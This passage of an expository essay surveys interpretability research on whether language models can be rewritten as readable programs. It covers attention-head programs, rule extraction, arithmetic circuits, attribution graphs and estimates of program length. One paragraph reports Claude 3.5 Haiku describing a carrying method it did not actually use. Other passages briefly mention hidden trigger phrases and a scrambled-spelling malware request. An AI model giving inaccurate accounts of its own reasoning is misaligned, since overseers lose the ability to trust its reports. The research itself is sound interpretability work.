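For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads (all but about six) and 99.9% of TinyLlama's (all but one), the best program was one that Claude wrote after studying a different head. Switching to that program raised the score by an average of 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.39 in TinyLlama. TinyLlama's heads therefore scored only about 0.35 on average with the programs written for them.

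Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. They may be right, and that would help readability, since a reader could learn a few common patterns and recognise them throughout the model. In Llama-3B, a small number of programs recur in nearly every layer. But the result also means that Claude's explanation of a head, based on that head's own data, was usually poor. The comments in the chosen code describe what Claude thought some other head was doing. They may fit this one by luck, or the program may have scored best because it attends to the first token, whatever its intended purpose.

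A readable program can also depend on an unreadable component. The second example on the Hayes and colleagues project page makes words attend to the words they are grammatically linked to, such as a verb and its subject. It finds these links by calling a spaCy parser, which is a trained neural network. The line that calls the parser is clear, but a full count of the program's length would have to include the parser's weights.

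The same program has a bug: it numbers words the way the parser does, but the table's rows follow the tokenizer, so entries are in the wrong place after the first word that the tokenizer splits. A reader can find this in a few minutes, which is an advantage of code over a matrix of weights. However, the attention head that the program describes doesn't have this bug.

More fundamentally, these functions imitate the heads without translating them. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 reads the residual stream, which by then contains the results of nine earlier blocks, while the program reads the original text. The program may produce the same table by a completely different method, such as calling a parser to find a link that the network computed over several layers. By the standard used for the small transformers, the functions match the heads' behaviour on sampled texts, with some evidence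 from inside the network that the match is good enough to keep the model working.

### What remains in the weights

A program supplies only the proportions $A_{ij}$ in the formula for a head's output. The matrices $W_O W_V$, which determine what the head copies, are unchanged, and so are all the MLPs. A program might show that "dog" attends to "the sleepy", but not what information the head copies from those words to "dog".

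In the smallest GPT-2, each head's attention table depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which have about 98,000 weights per head, or 14 million in all 144 heads. Perfect programs for every head's table would therefore replace about 11% of the model's 124 million weights, and programs for a quarter of the heads would replace about 3%. The remaining weights include the MLPs, which have nearly half of the model's total.

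### Rules for attention features in GPT-2

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) try to describe what a head transmits as well as where it attends, using rules derived from the weights. They also worked with the smallest GPT-2, but describe its activity in terms of features found with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They trained one with 2,048 features on each head's output, and took the input features from an existing dictionary of 24,576.

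For a given output feature, two numbers describe how the input features affect it:

$$\text{value}(k)=d_k^\top W_V^\top u, \qquad \text{attn}(q,k)=d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_k.$$

Here $d_k$ and $d_q$ are the directions of two input features, and $u$ is the direction used to detect the output feature. The first number is how much feature $k$ raises the output feature when a token attends to a token with feature $k$. The second is how strongly a token with feature $q$ attends to an earlier token with feature $k$. If both are high, the output feature turns on at $q$ when $k$ appears somewhere before it. Friedman and colleagues call this a skip-gram rule, because any number of words can come between the two.

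In the first layer the input features correspond to tokens, so the rules are easy to read. One output feature turns on at "then" if "If" appeared earlier, and this rule explains most of its activity. Another turns on in texts about cars. Its list of rules is longer, with pairs such as "vehicle … cruise" and "truck … seat", but still readable because each pair works independently.

Other rules require something to be absent. One feature turns on at the end of a web address, when "com" follows "://". It turns on for `http://video.cnbc.com` but not for `http://twitter.com`. The token "com" attends more strongly to "twitter" than to "://" (0.097 against 0.079). Because the head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, this leaves less for "://", and "twitter" itself contributes almost nothing to the feature (−0.007, against 0.119 for "://"). The feature means something like "a web address,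 unless Twitter is mentioned". Someone who looked only at the texts that turn it on would probably miss the exception, and a program fitted to children's stories would be unlikely to include it.

Rules of this kind seem to be common, though the paper's figures are inconsistent. The abstract reports them for over a quarter of the features in the first layer, the introduction for over a third, and a later section for a majority, apparently counting all layers. The rules become more frequent in higher layers. To check that the suppression was real, the researchers added the distracting word to the start of texts that normally turned the feature on. In the first layer, the feature's activity fell with each added copy, up to four.

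A few features follow counting rules. One responds more strongly when the word "games" appears several times. The three-line counting program extracted from a small transformer worked on the same principle, so counting isn't confined to toy tasks. But Friedman and colleagues give only isolated examples and have no automatic way to find the rest.

### A hundred rules per feature

Friedman and colleagues report that about 100 skip-gram rules are enough to describe most of the features well. The input dictionary allows about 600 million pairs of features for each output feature. The method takes the 100 inputs with the highest value scores, finds the 100 best partners for each, and ranks the resulting 10,000 pairs to find the most important.

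"Well" here refers to a fairly easy test. The rules have to predict whether a feature is on or off in a mix of the texts that activate it most strongly and random texts that don't activate it at all. Near misses, such as a Twitter address among other web addresses, will rarely turn up in the random half. The researchers acknowledge that their test favours rules that are too broad. The test also ignores how strongly the feature activates, which the next layer may depend on.

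GPT-2's 144 attention heads have about 295,000 output features. If each feature needed 100 rules to reach even this level of accuracy, the description of attention would have over 29 million rules, while the heads have only about 28 million weights. This is a rough upper estimate of the number of skip-gram rules, since some features may never be active and many rules could probably be merged. But it suggests that turning the weights into rules makes the description easier to read one line at a time without making it any shorter. Most of the rules would also be special cases, so knowing that "If" goes with "then" wouldn't help a reader guess the rule about Twitter.

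Rules in higher layers are less accurate and need more terms. Their inputs are features computed by earlier layers rather than tokens. These features need explanations of their own, and this method can't trace them back through the MLPs. Hayes and colleagues found the opposite trend in GPT-2, where later heads were easier to match. The two findings are compatible because a head with a very simple attention pattern can still transmit something complicated.

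Some attention also depends on several features at once. For example, "then" might attend to "If" only when the two are close together. One interaction raises the score, and another, based on position, lowers it. A rule with one feature on each side can't express this, and Friedman and colleagues leave it to future work.

### Attempts on larger models

Newer work on larger models has mostly explained selected parts of them. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) still describes the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. Its method breaks the comparison between two tokens into a few simpler components, some of which match categories of meaning, and can divide an attention score among them. A person could use these labelled causes of the score to interpret a single run of the model.

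*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes the problem easier by training the model further so that its attention becomes sparse, which leaves fewer connections to explain. In one example, the model has to get from "large" to its opposite, "small". A small set of heads responds to features for "large" and "opposite" at one position, carries the information to a later position, and transforms it into the representation of "small" on the way. Unlike the Python programs, this account includes what the heads transmit.

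Another approach is to have a language model do the investigating as well as the writing. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent that observes one component, proposes an explanation, and tests it by interfering with the component. If the test fails, the agent tries another explanation. They tried it on 84 small transformers built to carry out known RASP programs, so the correct answers were known. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent chose the right type of role, out of five, for 79% of the components, but its detailed descriptions scored only 0.58 out of 1. Its first guesses were usually sensible, and most of the failures came in planning and running the tests.

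They also tried ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent explained eight correctly, and with GPT-5.4, six correctly and three partly correctly. This is a promising result on a larger model than any that Hayes and colleagues used. However, other researchers had already found these components and published an analysis, which the agent may have remembered from training. Its explanations are also in English, so nobody can run them inside the model as they could with Python.

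*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced an interactive tool that lets people study how attention heads in large language models behave across many texts. The tool does not write an explanation of what a head does.

### Paying for accuracy with length

Hayes and colleagues concede that many of their high-scoring programs are not very complex, and they expect better coverage to require more varied and complex ones. Their earlier project page describes one way to raise the scores, which is to combine several programs and use regression to set the weight of each. For example, a head might be described as 0.6 times the first-token pattern plus 0.3 times the punctuation pattern, plus a small constant. This should fit better than any single program, but the reader wouldn't know why the fitted numbers have those values.

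The other way is to write out the exceptions. A program with the single rule "attend to the first token" is short and mostly right, and it becomes more accurate with added clauses for names, quotation marks, and web addresses that don't mention Twitter. Each clause is easy to read, but judging by Friedman and colleagues' rules, a single head could need thousands of them, and the program would still cover only one of the 144 heads in a very small language model.

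## How language models add numbers: one rule or many special cases

Addition has a short general procedure, whereas a rule about web addresses and Twitter may have no shorter form because no principle generates it. Schoolchildren solve 36 + 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5, and adding the carried 1 to 3 and 5, which gives 95. This procedure takes a few lines of code and works for numbers of any length, and MIPS extracted a version of it from a small recurrent network. If a language model's addition turned out to consist of special cases, the reason couldn't be that addition lacks a simple rule.

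At the other extreme, a model could in principle store every answer separately in a table, which would need 10,000 entries to cover the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A decompiled adder would presumably fall somewhere between a few lines and 10,000 entries.

### Thousands of neurons with a pattern each

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which have six to seven billion parameters, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", choosing problems where each number, including the answer, is a single token. To find the components that matter, they used a technique called activation patching. They ran a model on one problem and replaced a single component's output with its output on a different problem. If this pushed the answer towards that of the other problem, the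 component mattered.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, addition needs only six attention heads. Three of them copy the first number, the plus sign and the second number to the final position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. The researchers kept these six heads and every MLP, and replaced the activity of all other attention heads with its average. The resulting model scored 97%, on a scale where the full model scores 100% and a model with only average activity scores zero. The part they kept was still most of the model, because the MLPs hold most of its weights. But the researchers could also discard most of the neurons in the later MLPs, keeping about 200 per layer, or 3,200 over sixteen layers.

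Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits, or two equal numbers. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

Suppose three such neurons are active for 36 + 59. One raises the scores of numbers from 90 to 100, another raises the scores of numbers ending in 5, and the third raises the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. Below 200, only 25, 95 and 165 meet the last two conditions, and of these only 95 is between 90 and 100. So 95 is the only number whose score all three neurons raise, though each also raises the scores of other numbers.

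An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one such rule. It accepted a match if the rule and the neuron's strongest responses overlapped by at least 60%, so a rule can be wrong about many of the problems that activate its neuron. The labels do have some causal support. When the researchers switched off all the neurons with a given label, accuracy on problems that fit the label fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems.

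The labels would be incomplete as lines of a program, though, because they describe when a neuron is active but not how the network computes this. The rule for the subtraction neuron, for example, would begin `if 150 <= a - b <= 180`, and this condition already contains the subtraction.

The labels also don't explain the model's mistakes. On average, the problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons than the problems it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had suspected that it might fail when it had too few. But the neurons' combined boost to the correct answer was slightly smaller on the problems it got wrong. To predict a mistake, a reader would need to know the exact strength of many neurons on that problem, which the labels don't include.

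The researchers used training checkpoints published by Pythia's developers to check whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method or were developing into a better one, and found no sign of either. The heuristics were already the main source of correct answers at the earliest checkpoint where the model was good at arithmetic, and the final set formed gradually after that. In Huang and colleagues' copying model, by contrast, an extractable algorithm appeared near the end of training.

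### Numbers on dials

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) began with the variables instead of the neurons. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

In GPT-J, the activity for a number has a part that grows steadily with the number and parts that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark add a period of 100 and describe a number $a$ by nine values: $a$ itself, and

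$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\ \sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right)\quad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

They call the resulting shape a generalised helix. Each pair of values gives the position of a hand on a dial with $T$ marks. To add two numbers, the model turns each dial by the first number and then by the second, a method that earlier researchers had named the Clock algorithm. For 36 + 59, the dials read as follows:

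| Marks on the dial | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | its last two digits are 95 |

With perfect precision, the last dial would narrow the sum to 95 or 195, and the steadily growing part can distinguish between those two. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on this dial, compared with 36° on the dial with ten marks, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96.

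To test whether GPT-J uses these values, the researchers replaced its activity for the first number with the nine-value version. At the best layer, this had 86% of the effect that the real activity had on the correct answer's score. A polynomial with the same number of terms had 37% of the effect, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no relevant effect. GPT-J therefore seems to use these values, and a person can name them.

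Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the order of the steps in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers to the final position. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into scores for the possible answers. The researchers couldn't find how the MLPs combine the angles. They suspect the MLPs use an identity such as $\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$, which would be the line that does the adding in a decompiled program, but they couldn't isolate it in the model.

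A faithful version is also much longer than the idea behind it. GPT-J can still complete 80% of the prompts when only 4,587 of its neurons, about 1%, work normally and the rest are held at their average. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a formula to the input of each of these 4,587 neurons. Each formula has 27 constants, made up of a slope for each of $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, plus a strength and an offset for each of these quantities on each of the four dials. Together, the formulas have about 124,000 constants, over twelve times the number of entries in the complete table of answers. They replace nearly 19 million input weights, so they compress the network a great deal, but they give only about 75% of the performance of the real neuron inputs. If the two percentages multiply, the model would complete about 60% of the prompts using the formulas.

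Even the variables have exceptions. GPT-J's representation of numbers jumps at 100, which suggests that it encodes three-digit numbers differently. The helix also does worse than a standard statistical summary of the same size when the task is to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve $x-a=0$. If someone named the variable `number` after studying addition, the name would omit information that other parts of the program use.

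### Two paths through Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a tool called an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59. Anthropic released this lightweight commercial model in October 2024.

To make such a graph, they first train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to stand in for the model's MLPs. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it produces the MLPs' outputs from their inputs. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active per token.

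For a single prompt, the researchers keep the attention patterns from the real run fixed and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output is off. With these parts frozen, the input to any feature $t$ is a plain sum over the earlier features $s$, together with similar terms for the tokens and the corrections:

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the earlier feature and $w_{s\to t}$ the strength of the connection. Each term becomes an arrow in the graph. The researchers then remove the weak arrows, label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

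In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum. Features for "near 36" and "near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another path computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates one for "the sum ends in 5". Together the two paths give 95.

The researchers checked this by forcing groups of features to the negative of their usual activity. Doing this to the features for "ends in 6" made Haiku output 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, doing it to "ends in 9" should give 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but Haiku output 91. The graph correctly shows which part of the answer depends on which path, but it doesn't reliably predict the answer after features are changed.

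Haiku's own explanation would not have revealed how it adds. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked it how it had got 95. It described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph for that conversation contained the same two paths as before.

At least some of the special cases, such as features for single pairs of digits, result from how a network is built. A feature that reads the two numbers directly adds a contribution from each and is active if the total is above zero. To detect "the sum is 5", it would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. This is impossible because the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 contain the same four contributions as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two totals are above zero, at least one of the other two must be as well. The network therefore needs an intermediate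 step, which the features for pairs of digits provide.

These features are also active in text that isn't written as arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 and 9 was active in a list of academic citations, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The answer is 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When they swapped the feature for the one for 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to work out the minute at which an observation ended. One entry in the program's digit table would therefore be used for many kinds of text. Researchers have not yet explained how the model recognises that a citation requires addition.

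Ameisen and colleagues don't give a percentage for how much of Haiku's addition the graph explains. They give a general figure for a smaller, 18-layer model. When the transcoder replaced all of that model's MLPs, its next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts, excluding those that were too easy. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features play a prominent part in two-digit addition.

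### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how the models encode numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe what individual neurons do with that encoding. A neuron that responds to one position on the ten-mark dial is active for sums that end in a certain digit, so Nikankin and colleagues would label it with a rule about that digit. A neuron that responds to a broad stretch of the hundred-mark dial would look like a rule about a range. Ameisen and colleagues regard the two views as complementary, and some of the features they found in Haiku resemble the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted. They add that the heuristics feed into one another in stages, so "graph" is a better word than "bag".

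Researchers still disagree about how much the compact description leaves out. GPT-J gets about one sum in five wrong, so it can't be carrying out the rotations exactly. If it were, a reader could predict every answer from a few lines and ignore the irregularities of individual neurons. Some of Haiku's features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, can't be described as positions on a dial. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods that a model uses together. The evidence so far suggests that a decompiled adder would have a few variables that a person could name and thousands of approximate rules for using them.

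*Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a later paper, identifies another mechanism, separate circuits for separate digit positions, and confirms by intervention that these circuits affect the answer. In 36 + 59 = 95, one group of components would be responsible for the 9 and another for the 5. This fits Haiku's path for the last digit better than its path for rough size. The paper concludes that there is still no unified account of how language models do basic arithmetic.

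Another open question is whether a model uses the same neurons for "36 + 59", "thirty-six plus fifty-nine" and a line of code that adds the two numbers. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines this question. Separate rules for each format would multiply the length of the decompiled program. The citation example suggests that Haiku shares at least some rules across formats.

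The evidence also covers only a small part of addition. The three main accounts concern numbers short enough to be single tokens. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) has the same restriction, and tests arithmetic on only one of its models, a Llama, because the others split most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that process numbers one digit at a time may work differently, since the method people learn at school depends on separating the digits. The models in the three accounts also date from 2024 or earlier. The 70-billion-parameter Llama gave results similar to the smaller models' results, but that is weak evidence about today's largest models.

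### Reading one run at a time

An attribution graph is like the record a programmer gets by stepping through a program in a debugger. It shows only the operations that mattered for one input. If the graph is correct, it makes the model readable for that input, much as a doctor could follow one patient's path through Lipton's enormous decision tree.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A trained person can often spot the key steps within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, but needs more time to confirm it with experiments. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words.

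Much of that time is due to the size of the graphs. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, and pruning often still leaves hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows. At an hour per graph, reading a separate graph for each of the 10,000 two-digit sums would take one person about five years of full-time work.

For addition, the researchers could see what each feature does across the whole task by plotting its activity on a 100 by 100 grid of sums. A feature for sums ending in 5 appears as a set of diagonal stripes. The plots also exposed labelling mistakes. From examples of ordinary text, the researchers had labelled the feature for 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. Ordinary language has no such grid, and Ameisen and colleagues expect labelling errors to be much worse for subjects like the many degrees of refusal.

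The method fails on some runs. In one, Haiku was asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options. The graph shows that it answered "B" because a feature marked B as correct, but not how the model identified the correct option. That choice depended on attention, which the method holds fixed. In another run, the prompt used scrambled spelling to request malicious software. Nearly everything at the scrambled words was unexplained correction, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

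A graph also omits any rule that the prompt doesn't activate, so it can't show how a model would respond to a rare trigger phrase unless the phrase is in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues accept that if their present methods found no problems in a model, that would be only modest evidence that the model is safe.

In May 2025, Anthropic released its circuit tracing tools to the public (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Anyone can now generate graphs for popular models with public weights and explore them on a website, but people still have to read the graphs.

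### A long tail of rules

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known theoretical reason to expect many special cases. It tries to explain why a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls smoothly as the model grows, while particular abilities can appear suddenly. It proposes that knowledge and skills come in discrete pieces, called quanta, that a model has either learned or not, and that the model learns the most frequently used pieces first.

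Suppose that the $k$-th most useful skill is needed in a share of predictions proportional to $1/k^{1+\alpha}$, for some positive number $\alpha$. When a model has learned the first $n$ skills, the share of predictions that still need a missing one is

$$\sum_{k>n}\frac{c}{k^{1+\alpha}}\approx\frac{c}{\alpha}\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where $c$ makes all the shares add up to one. If every missing skill costs the same amount of extra error, the avoidable part of the loss falls as a power of $n$. Larger models have room for more skills, so their loss falls along the same kind of curve, as researchers observe. The single sudden steps disappear in the average.

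The formula also shows how many rules a decompiled program would need if each skill were one rule and each case needed exactly one:

| Share of cases covered | Rules needed when use falls as $1/k^2$ | Rules needed when use falls as $1/k^{1.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 59 |
| 99% | 61 | about 5,900 |
| 99.9% | 608 | about 590,000 |
| 99.99% | 6,079 | about 59 million |

Reducing the uncovered share tenfold multiplies the number of rules by $10^{1/\alpha}$, which is ten in the middle column and a hundred in the last. At Huang and colleagues' 90% threshold, a person could read either program in an afternoon. At 99.99%, the shorter program would fill a book and the longer one would fill a library, and nearly all of the added lines would cover very rare cases.

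Attribution graphs show a similar pattern on a small scale. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues compared four levels of pruning and scored each by the share of the graph's influence that the remaining nodes account for. The score was 58% with 27 nodes and 70% with 55, but going from 137 nodes to 236 raised it only from 83% to 87%.

The direct evidence for the theory is more limited. Michaud and colleagues confirmed its predictions on artificial datasets built from separate tasks. They also automatically grouped language models' predictions into skills and found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed the expected power law, a result they call tentative. The theory also leaves open how much code a skill would take, and adding two-digit numbers could be one skill or three thousand.

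### Evidence against a long tail

According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory often predicts the effect of model size on loss accurately but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with the number of training steps. The same paper presents rival models of how skills are learned, some of which match certain measurements better. Since several explanations are compatible with a smooth loss curve, the curve can't by itself show that a network consists of a long list of rules.

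A better objection is that rules can combine, as they do in addition. The table above assumes one rule per case, but rules for the hundred pairs of last digits, together with a set of rules for rough size, can cover all 10,000 sums. If most rare behaviour came from unusual combinations of common rules, the program would stop growing long before it reached 99.99% accuracy. One could test this by decompiling a model to 90% accuracy, raising the requirement in steps, and counting how many of the remaining cases need a new rule.

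Larger models seem to share more features between cases. Anthropic found that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. A general feature for "large" can replace separate ones for English, French and Chinese. If sharing keeps increasing with model size, the number of rules would grow more slowly than the number of things a model can do.

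But counting features is an unreliable way to tell how many rules a model uses, because the count depends on the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and the features became narrower as the transcoder's dictionary grew. Some apparent special cases may therefore be parts of one general rule that the transcoder has split up.

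The models' mistakes would be a cleaner test. Llama 3.1 8B gets about 200 of the 10,000 two-digit sums wrong. If a short program could predict which 200, even the exceptions would follow a rule, and that would be strong evidence against an irreducible tail. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that all three of their models have more trouble with larger numbers. This suggests that a model is more likely to get 97 + 98 wrong than 36 + 59, but it is not nearly enough to predict which 200 sums Llama misses.

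## How large a frontier model's program would be

No one has decompiled a frontier model, so any figure for the length of its program is an estimate. Some researchers have counted the features they can find inside a large model, which gives a rough idea of how many variables the program would need. Others have measured how much information a network can store in its weights, which helps estimate how much the program would have to contain.

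### Millions of features from one layer

OpenAI and Anthropic have both trained sparse autoencoders on their own commercial models. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary of 16 million features built from GPT-4's activity on 40 billion tokens. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary of about 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

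These totals include features that seem never to turn on. About 65% of the features in Anthropic's dictionary stayed off over a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million in use. OpenAI's dictionary is smaller, but only 7% of its features were inactive, which leaves about 15 million. The transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues later trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku has to cover every layer, but with 30 million features it is no larger than Anthropic's earlier dictionary.

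The two dictionaries from 2024 each cover a single layer, halfway through Sonnet and five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimates that a full map of a frontier model's concepts may need "billions or trillions of features", but gives no calculation for this range. Gao and colleagues report a trend that also suggests a large number. Among models of different sizes that share GPT-4's design, the larger ones needed larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy.

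A feature count also depends on how researchers set up the dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reproduce any activity perfectly with only one feature active at a time, because it would have a separate feature for every possible state. It would be a lookup table with no structure. A count in the trillions might therefore be due as much to this way of describing networks as to GPT-4 itself.

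A large enough dictionary would be larger than the model itself. Each feature is a direction, so writing it down takes as many numbers as the residual stream has. If a frontier model's residual stream has 10,000 numbers (a guess, since companies rarely publish this), a billion features would take 10 trillion numbers, ten times as many as a trillion-parameter model has. As with the exact D-RASP programs, having labelled variables would make the description much longer.

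Features are only variables, so the program would also need code to compute each one. Friedman and colleagues needed about 100 rules per feature to describe attention in GPT-2. At that rate, the 15 million working features from one layer of GPT-4 would need 1.5 billion rules.

Many of these variables would have poor names or none. OpenAI concedes that many of the GPT-4 features turn on with no clear pattern. Even a convincing name can be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature, found in earlier work, that turns on at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scored highly because it covers every case where the feature is on and the scoring method gave little weight to the many cases where it is off. The researchers expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

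### What the dictionaries leave out

To see how much of GPT-4 their dictionary captured, Gao and colleagues replaced the activity at that layer with the dictionary's reconstruction and let the rest of the network run. The usual score for this test is

$$1-\frac{L_{\text{dictionary}}-L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{erased}}-L_{\text{model}}},$$

where each $L$ is a loss, and $L_{\text{erased}}$ is the one that results when researchers set all the activity at the layer to zero. By this measure the dictionary scored 98.2%. But Gao and colleagues consider the score misleading, and they also compared the result with ordinary training. With the dictionary in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

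The two figures are compatible because erasing a whole layer does so much damage that a dictionary can score well while still doing a lot of damage itself. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 3 with the dictionary and 13 with the layer erased. The dictionary adds 1 to the loss and erasure adds 11, so the score is 1 − 1/11, or 91%, but a rise from 2 to 3 makes a language model much worse. Bushnaq complains in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, that few people outside the field realise this. He knew of no dictionary that did better than OpenAI's, and guessed that most leave the model performing like one trained with 1% to 10% of the original compute. That damage comes from replacing one layer, and a full decompilation would have to replace them all.

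A comment in the same thread gives a reason to think that even these measurements overstate how much of the model a dictionary captures. If someone destroyed 95% of GPT-4's circuits, the remaining 5% might still get most of the common predictions roughly right. We would expect this if a model consists largely of rarely used rules. A dictionary could then omit most of the program and still do fairly well on average text, so its number of features would be a poor guide to the number required.

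### How much a weight can hold

Measuring stored information avoids the question of what counts as a feature. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and the employer determined the city where they worked. A model couldn't infer where someone had studied from the other details, so it had to store that fact to answer reliably.

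Allen-Zhu and Li had generated the facts, so they knew exactly how much information the facts contained. Choosing one of 300 universities takes $\log_2 300$, or 8.2 bits, and choosing one of 67,200 birth dates takes 16 bits. One person's details come to about 48 bits, plus a few to specify the name. They used a trained model's accuracy to calculate the smallest number of bits it must have stored.

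The models consistently stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, whether they were deep or shallow, large or small. At that rate, a model with 100 million weights can hold the details of about 4 million people. But the models reached 2 bits only if each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, they stored 1 bit per weight. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Frontier models learn from mixed web text, where many facts appear only a few times, so they may well store less than 2 bits of useful knowledge per weight.

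Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, removed facts and language altogether and trained models on random sequences of tokens. They define what a model has memorised as the number of bits it saves when someone uses it to compress the data:

$$\text{memorised}=H(\text{data})-H(\text{data}\mid\text{model}).$$

If a dataset takes 10 million bits to write down, but only 6 million with the model's help, the model has memorised 4 million bits of it. Morris and colleagues gave each model larger and larger datasets until the amount memorised levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the digits in a weight hold no memorised data.

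The exact value seems to vary with the model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same procedure with a different family of transformers and got about 0.8 bits per weight. The models in Morris and colleagues' main table of capacities also have only about 80,000 to 7 million weights, so applying the result to a trillion-parameter model means extrapolating by a factor of more than 100,000.

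These experiments all measure capacity, which is how much data a network can hold when it can't compress that data. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise until they are full, then begin to replace memorised details with general patterns. Nobody knows how much of a frontier model's capacity is in use, or how much of what it holds affects what it does.

### Twenty billion lines

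None of these papers estimates the length of a program, but a rough calculation is easy. Suppose that a frontier model has a trillion weights. Companies don't publish the sizes of their leading models, but Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models with public weights that have up to 1.6 trillion. At 2 bits per weight, a trillion weights hold 2 trillion bits. Suppose also that a line of code holds 100 bits, which is about 40 characters at 2.5 bits each. The program would then have

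$$\frac{10^{12}\times 2}{100}=2\times 10^{10}$$

lines, or 20 billion. If a person reads 300 lines an hour, for 2,000 hours a year, going through it once would take about 33,000 years. A team of a thousand would need 33 years.

The last two assumptions, about lines of code and reading speed, don't come from measurements, and all four could easily be wrong by a lot. The table shows how the estimate changes when one of them is ten times larger or smaller.

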